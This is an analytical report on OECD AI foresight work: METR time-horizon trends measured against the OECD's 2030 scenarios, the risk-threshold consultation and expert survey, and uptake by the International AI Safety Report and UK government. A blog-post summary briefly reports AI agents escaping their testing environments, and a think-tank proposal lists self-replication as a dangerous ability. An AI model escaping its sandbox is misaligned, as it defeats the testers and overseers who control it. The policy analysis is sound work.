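AI passed the stall scenario's limit for software before publication. The limit was just over four and a half hours before rounding. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its results in December 2025. Cotra, who works at METR, put the next version, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test it.

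In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons had reached up to 27 hours and were doubling about every 3.6 months. On the OECD's accelerating path, the first doubling takes 7 months, the next 6.3 and the one after that 5.7. This gives a horizon of about 12 hours by late November 2026 if counted from August 2025, when METR published its GPT-5 result, or about 9 hours if counted from October 2025, when the OECD's evidence ends. The continuing path gives 8 to 11 hours, so the two paths differ little by that date, and both are well below the reported 27 hours. At the new pace, AI would pass the slowing scenario's 2030 level of 48 hours in early 2027.

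The 27-hour figure comes from a different set of tasks, however, so part of the jump from 137 minutes could come from the change of test. METR had warned that its old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it has since added longer and harder tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, found that different assumptions changed doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error that large had inflated the times for only the new tasks, the corrected horizon would be about 12 hours, level with the accelerating path.

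It's also possible that progress barely accelerated and the OECD started with too slow a rate. Its seven-month doubling time is an average going back to 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision published days before the OECD paper, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or just over four months. Doubling 137 minutes every 131 days from August 2025 gives almost 28 hours by 20 November 2026, close to what METR then measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the speed-up to the first reasoning models in 2024. On this reading, "progress continues" was roughly the right scenario, and only its numbers were too low.

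The long-run average has another weakness. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This barely affects the comparison with November 2026, because GPT-5 was already past the easier range, but it is a good reason not to trust a constant doubling time over many years.

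More direct evidence for the mechanism behind the accelerating scenario comes from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. This is stronger evidence than the trials of coding assistants that the OECD had in 2025, because it concerns AI research itself. But outsiders can't check most of it. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

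### Tasks that are hard to check

The nine experts expected AI to advance quickly in mathematics and programming and more slowly in open-ended work. So far they have been right. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this method.

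AI models still have weak judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which experiments to run is a large part of research, so this weakness could hold back the feedback loop in the accelerating scenario even while AI writes excellent code.

A plateau is still possible too. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop. But the stall they describe, in which the systems of 2030 are much like those of 2025, can no longer happen, at least in software. A government planning for a plateau should now assume a much higher one.

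### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

There is a reasonable case for leaving probabilities out. The experts had little confidence in their own predictions, and an average of nine uncertain guesses would have looked more reliable than it was. Officials who are given probabilities are also tempted to plan only for the most likely future. If Hobbs and colleagues had given acceleration a 10% probability in October 2025, many ministries would probably have disregarded it.

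But a scenario that the evidence can't rule out could have a 2% chance or a 40% chance of happening. Presenting the four scenarios side by side also makes them look about equally likely, which is not what the experts thought.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between roughly 15 and 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to the original guess, although the tasks had changed. Despite the uncertainty, the forecast was more useful than any of the OECD's four paths because readers could use its range and probability to judge how surprising a result was.

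Forecasts can also change quickly. After METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all came to expect that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed it down. In August the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. A ministry can't rewrite its budget every time forecasters change their minds, and a set of scenarios gives it something steadier to plan around.

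*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, groups its five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, with no separate category for a complete stall. The scenarios also differ in matters such as how widely people use AI, whether it replaces or complements workers, and how far countries cooperate. Hobbs and colleagues discuss adoption and regulation mainly as things that could speed up or slow down AI, and their scenarios describe little beyond what AI can do. The British scenarios are probably more useful to an employment ministry, since the same AI system could lead to very different job markets. The OECD's are easier to check against events, and within ten months its software projections had proved too low.

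## How far has this work reached OECD AI policy?

The OECD's foresight work on AI has contributed to a public consultation, an international scientific report and a set of British government scenarios. There is much less evidence that this work has changed policy. The OECD's published explanation for the 2024 revision of its main AI standard doesn't mention foresight, and the OECD does not appear to have adopted any of the risk thresholds it consulted on.

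### The OECD AI Principles

The main standard is the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, better known as the OECD AI Principles. Forty-two countries adopted it in 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Five of its ten principles set out values for people who develop or use AI, such as respect for human rights and transparency about how systems work. The other five recommend policies to governments. OECD recommendations aren't legally binding, but the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN all use the OECD's definition of an AI system and its lifecycle in their rules or guidance. Helping to revise the Principles would therefore be one of the most effective things an OECD foresight team could do.

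The OECD updated its AI Principles in May 2024. The Expert Group on AI Futures had first met ten months earlier, and OECD staff already had its early survey results, so the group had time to influence the revision. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) attributes the update to new technological and policy developments. It describes the expert group's work elsewhere but doesn't connect it with the revision. The explanation is only one sentence long, and the committee papers behind the revision may give more detail. Without a record linking the two, the overlap in dates isn't evidence that the group influenced the revision.

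### Foresight in *Steering AI's Future*

The AI division wrote *Steering AI's Future*, and Kierzenkowski, Docherty and Hobbs from the Strategic Foresight Unit commented on it. The draft went to several groups of government delegates, including the Working Party on AI Governance. In December 2024 the Digital Policy Committee, which oversees that working party, approved it for publication, and it came out in February 2025. The approval didn't commit any government to a new policy.

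The paper is about anticipatory governance, which means making policy for a technology before its effects are clear and revising the policy as evidence arrives. An earlier OECD framework divides this into five elements, and Perset and colleagues match each one with existing work on AI.

The OECD sets out guiding values in its AI Principles and runs an online catalogue where developers share and compare tools for putting them into practice, such as methods for reducing bias. Its AI Incidents Monitor gathers strategic intelligence, meaning information for long-term decisions, by using machine learning to find and classify international press reports of AI-related harm. The monitor misses whatever journalists don't cover, and the OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by public oversight bodies.

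The third element is stakeholder engagement. For example, the OECD has held a public consultation on how to classify AI systems by their possible effects on people and the planet. Perset and colleagues add that governments should consult citizens only when their answers can still influence the decision.

Regulatory sandboxes are an example of agile regulation. A regulator waives some legal requirements so that a company can test a product, usually for about six months, and the regulator learns whether the rules need changing. Norway's data protection authority opened a sandbox in 2020 for AI projects that use personal data. As an example of international co-operation, Perset and colleagues cite a partnership in which the UN and the OECD will regularly assess AI's risks and opportunities.

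Perset and colleagues treat foresight mainly as a part of strategic intelligence that complements monitoring. Scenarios can cover problems that haven't begun yet, which an incidents monitor can't detect. Their main example is the Expert Group on AI Futures, and they reprint the group's lists of ten benefits, ten risks and ten policies from the November 2024 report. They also explain that governments can use foresight to stress-test policies, but they don't name an AI policy that has been tested this way.

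Foresight could have helped with the other elements too. For example, a regulator planning a six-month sandbox might ask what happens if AI advances so fast that the company replaces the model before the test ends. But Perset and colleagues set out to map existing work, and most of that work had developed without the unit. *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies*, the OECD's short summary for its blog, covers all five elements without using the word "foresight".

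### Acting without probabilities

Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé address a related problem in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, posted on the OECD.AI blog on 4 December 2026. The post gives their own views, not the OECD's. It begins with recent incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments.

Traditional risk assessment requires estimating how likely a harmful event is and how severe it would be. Régis and colleagues argue that for many AI risks nobody can make these estimates with confidence. There is little historical evidence, the models change quickly, and tests don't always predict how a system will behave once people use it. For instance, we may know that AI can help with certain cyberattacks without knowing how many more attacks to expect across an economy.

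They therefore recommend that governments instead make society less vulnerable, limit how far harm can spread, and preserve their ability to adapt as they learn more. For example, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is better protected against cyberattacks, whether the chance of one is 1% or 30%. The recommendation draws on a guide that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

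This approach fits well with the unit's scenarios, which can reveal vulnerabilities without probabilities. It also shares their main limitation, because a government deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first still needs a rough idea of what is likely. The approach offers less protection against a catastrophe so severe that society can't recover and adapt.

### The consultation on risk thresholds

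A risk threshold is a point fixed in advance at which an AI system needs further assessment or safeguards. On 26 July 2024 the OECD opened a public consultation on such thresholds, on behalf of the three co-chairs of the Expert Group on AI Futures. At a summit in Seoul that May, 27 countries and 16 AI companies had committed to setting thresholds. The EU and the United States had already introduced requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

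In *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the OECD linked the project to the expert group's finding that controlling the development and release of high-risk systems was among the most important actions available. This directly connects the foresight work to a specific policy tool. It explains why the OECD studied thresholds, although the commitments in Seoul gave it another good reason.

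The consultation asked six questions:

- What publications on thresholds are useful?
- How suitable are thresholds based on compute?
- What other types would be valuable?
- How can governments or companies set thresholds and measure systems against them?
- What should be required of a system that exceeds one?
- What else should the OECD keep in mind?

Forty-five people responded. Most of those who discussed compute thresholds wanted to combine them with other kinds of threshold, while three thought compute alone was enough and four strongly opposed using it. Ten suggested using scenario planning to identify thresholds, which would have given the unit's methods a practical role.

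### What 166 experts thought

A survey of experts followed in September and October 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports both sets of results. Three of its six authors worked at OECD.AI and the others at research institutes and the University of Oxford. Hobbs gave feedback, but the unit did not write the paper.

Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part. They scored 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows how strongly they agreed that each type of threshold should exist.

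| Type of threshold | What it is based on | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, and whether safeguards are adequate | 1.13 |
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | 1.07 |
| Red line | Abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 |
| Training compute threshold | The computing power used to train a model | 0.28 |

Compute scored low despite its practical advantages. Regulators can measure it before a model is released, and outsiders can check the figure. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do and an even rougher one to the harm it might cause, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities with less of it. The experts firmly agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a system is unacceptably risky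 (1.20). They mildly supported using it to choose which systems to examine more closely (0.68). The statement that some thresholds should be based on compute divided them most.

The experts agreed much more about who should be in charge. The highest-scoring statement was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), followed by a warning that conflicts of interest could affect how thresholds are set (1.54). They strongly opposed leaving the decision to AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that included both, along with academics, civil society and people affected by the risks.

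The hardest question was what should happen when a system crosses a threshold. The experts thought a company should pause development if a model crossed a red line (1.27). For risk thresholds, they wanted further checks before release (1.49), but their average rating for a strict rule, such as a ban on releasing the system, was exactly zero. Schuett and colleagues attribute that result mainly to unreliable methods of estimating risk. That worry is reasonable, but if crossing a threshold has no fixed consequence, a company can easily argue that its own system is safe enough.

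The survey probably overstates support for thresholds, because it had no question on whether they were a good idea. The sample was also far from representative. Of the 379 people invited, 268 came from OECD.AI's own network, and about 61% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Every question was optional, and the number of answers fell from around 160 for the first statements to around 113 for the last. The paper's completion figures don't add up, because it reports 116 people who completed the survey and 55 who didn't, which makes 171.

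The comparison between sectors is especially weak. On average, people from private companies slightly opposed using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else favoured it (0.79). A gap that size would matter to a regulator, since companies would have to comply. But the private-sector averages are all multiples of 1/12, and the other group's are all multiples of 1/33. This suggests that Schuett and colleagues compared about 12 people from private companies with 33 others, and 12 is too few to represent the AI industry.

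### Interim thresholds and the Paris summit

One industry response to the consultation took no position on whether AI risk thresholds should exist or how to set them. Scarpelli and Sankararaman wrote *Comments to the OECD's public consultation on AI risk thresholds* on behalf of ACT | The App Association, which represents small technology companies. They supported "responsible and pro-innovation governance" and asked the OECD to align with two of the association's own documents, one containing its AI principles and the other dividing responsibility for healthcare AI among developers, distributors and users.

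The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, made a much more definite proposal in *AI risk thresholds*. CFG wrote it for governments due to attend the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, not for the OECD consultation. It wanted these governments to set interim thresholds immediately, based on training compute and on whether a model had dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological agents, replicating itself, or rewriting and improving its own code. Experts would then refine the thresholds as evidence improved. CFG pointed out that regulators in radiology and food safety already rely on expert consensus where experimental data are scarce.

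The argument is strongest for abilities that could cause irreversible harm, because conclusive evidence might not arrive until the harm is done. It is weaker for compute, where a limit can soon become outdated. The approach would depend heavily on the promised revisions, which CFG wanted the series of AI summits to handle at first, and perhaps a more formal body later.

At the summit, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI division brought together specialists from AI companies, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the threshold used in aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures preventing safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants doubted that anyone could calculate such a figure for AI, which has a short record of incidents and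 a very wide range of uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

The session ended with open questions about how to measure risk, how to build consensus and what to do when a system crosses a threshold. The OECD reported no agreed threshold, and six months later Schuett and colleagues were still calling for more research. The OECD does not appear to have adopted a threshold since.

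### The International AI Safety Report

The scenarios for 2030 went to the delegates of the Global Partnership on AI, and Hobbs and colleagues thank nine delegations for their comments, including those of Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, which aren't OECD members. Government officials therefore read the scenarios closely enough to respond before publication, but the paper carries a warning not to treat it as the official view of the OECD or its members.

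The scenarios also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science for governments that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The OECD says they "contributed empirical foresight to the safety assessment". In the foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), Yoshua Bengio writes that the team drew on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts. According to the report's executive summary, progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically, the same range as in the OECD's four scenarios.

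The two projects shared many people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Bengio chaired the safety report and was one of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD scenarios. Six of the other eight, including Stuart Russell, were senior advisers to the safety report. Hobbs and colleagues also thank several of the report's writers for their input. This overlap helps explain how the scenarios reached the report so quickly.

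The report gives the scenarios a wide audience. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it, and ministers from the United Kingdom and India wrote forewords. But Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, so its use of the scenarios shows only that they became part of the evidence available to governments.

### Use by the British government

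The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* provides better evidence of use by a government. It includes the OECD paper in its references and names Hobbs, by then listed under the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, among its outside experts. The two documents also share some wording. In the fastest scenario of each, AI-guided robots "handle complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles". The British authors almost certainly worked from the OECD's descriptions of what AI might be able to do.

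By the time the British report came out, the Department of Health and Social Care had adapted three of the five scenarios to test its plans. It asked how each future would affect patients, staff and the care system, and checked the results with clinicians, regulators and others. The department started by assuming highly capable AI, so it chose only scenarios in which progress continues or takes off. That left out a slowdown, to which the OECD had given as much space as the other possibilities. The case study in the British report does not name any health policy that changed as a result.
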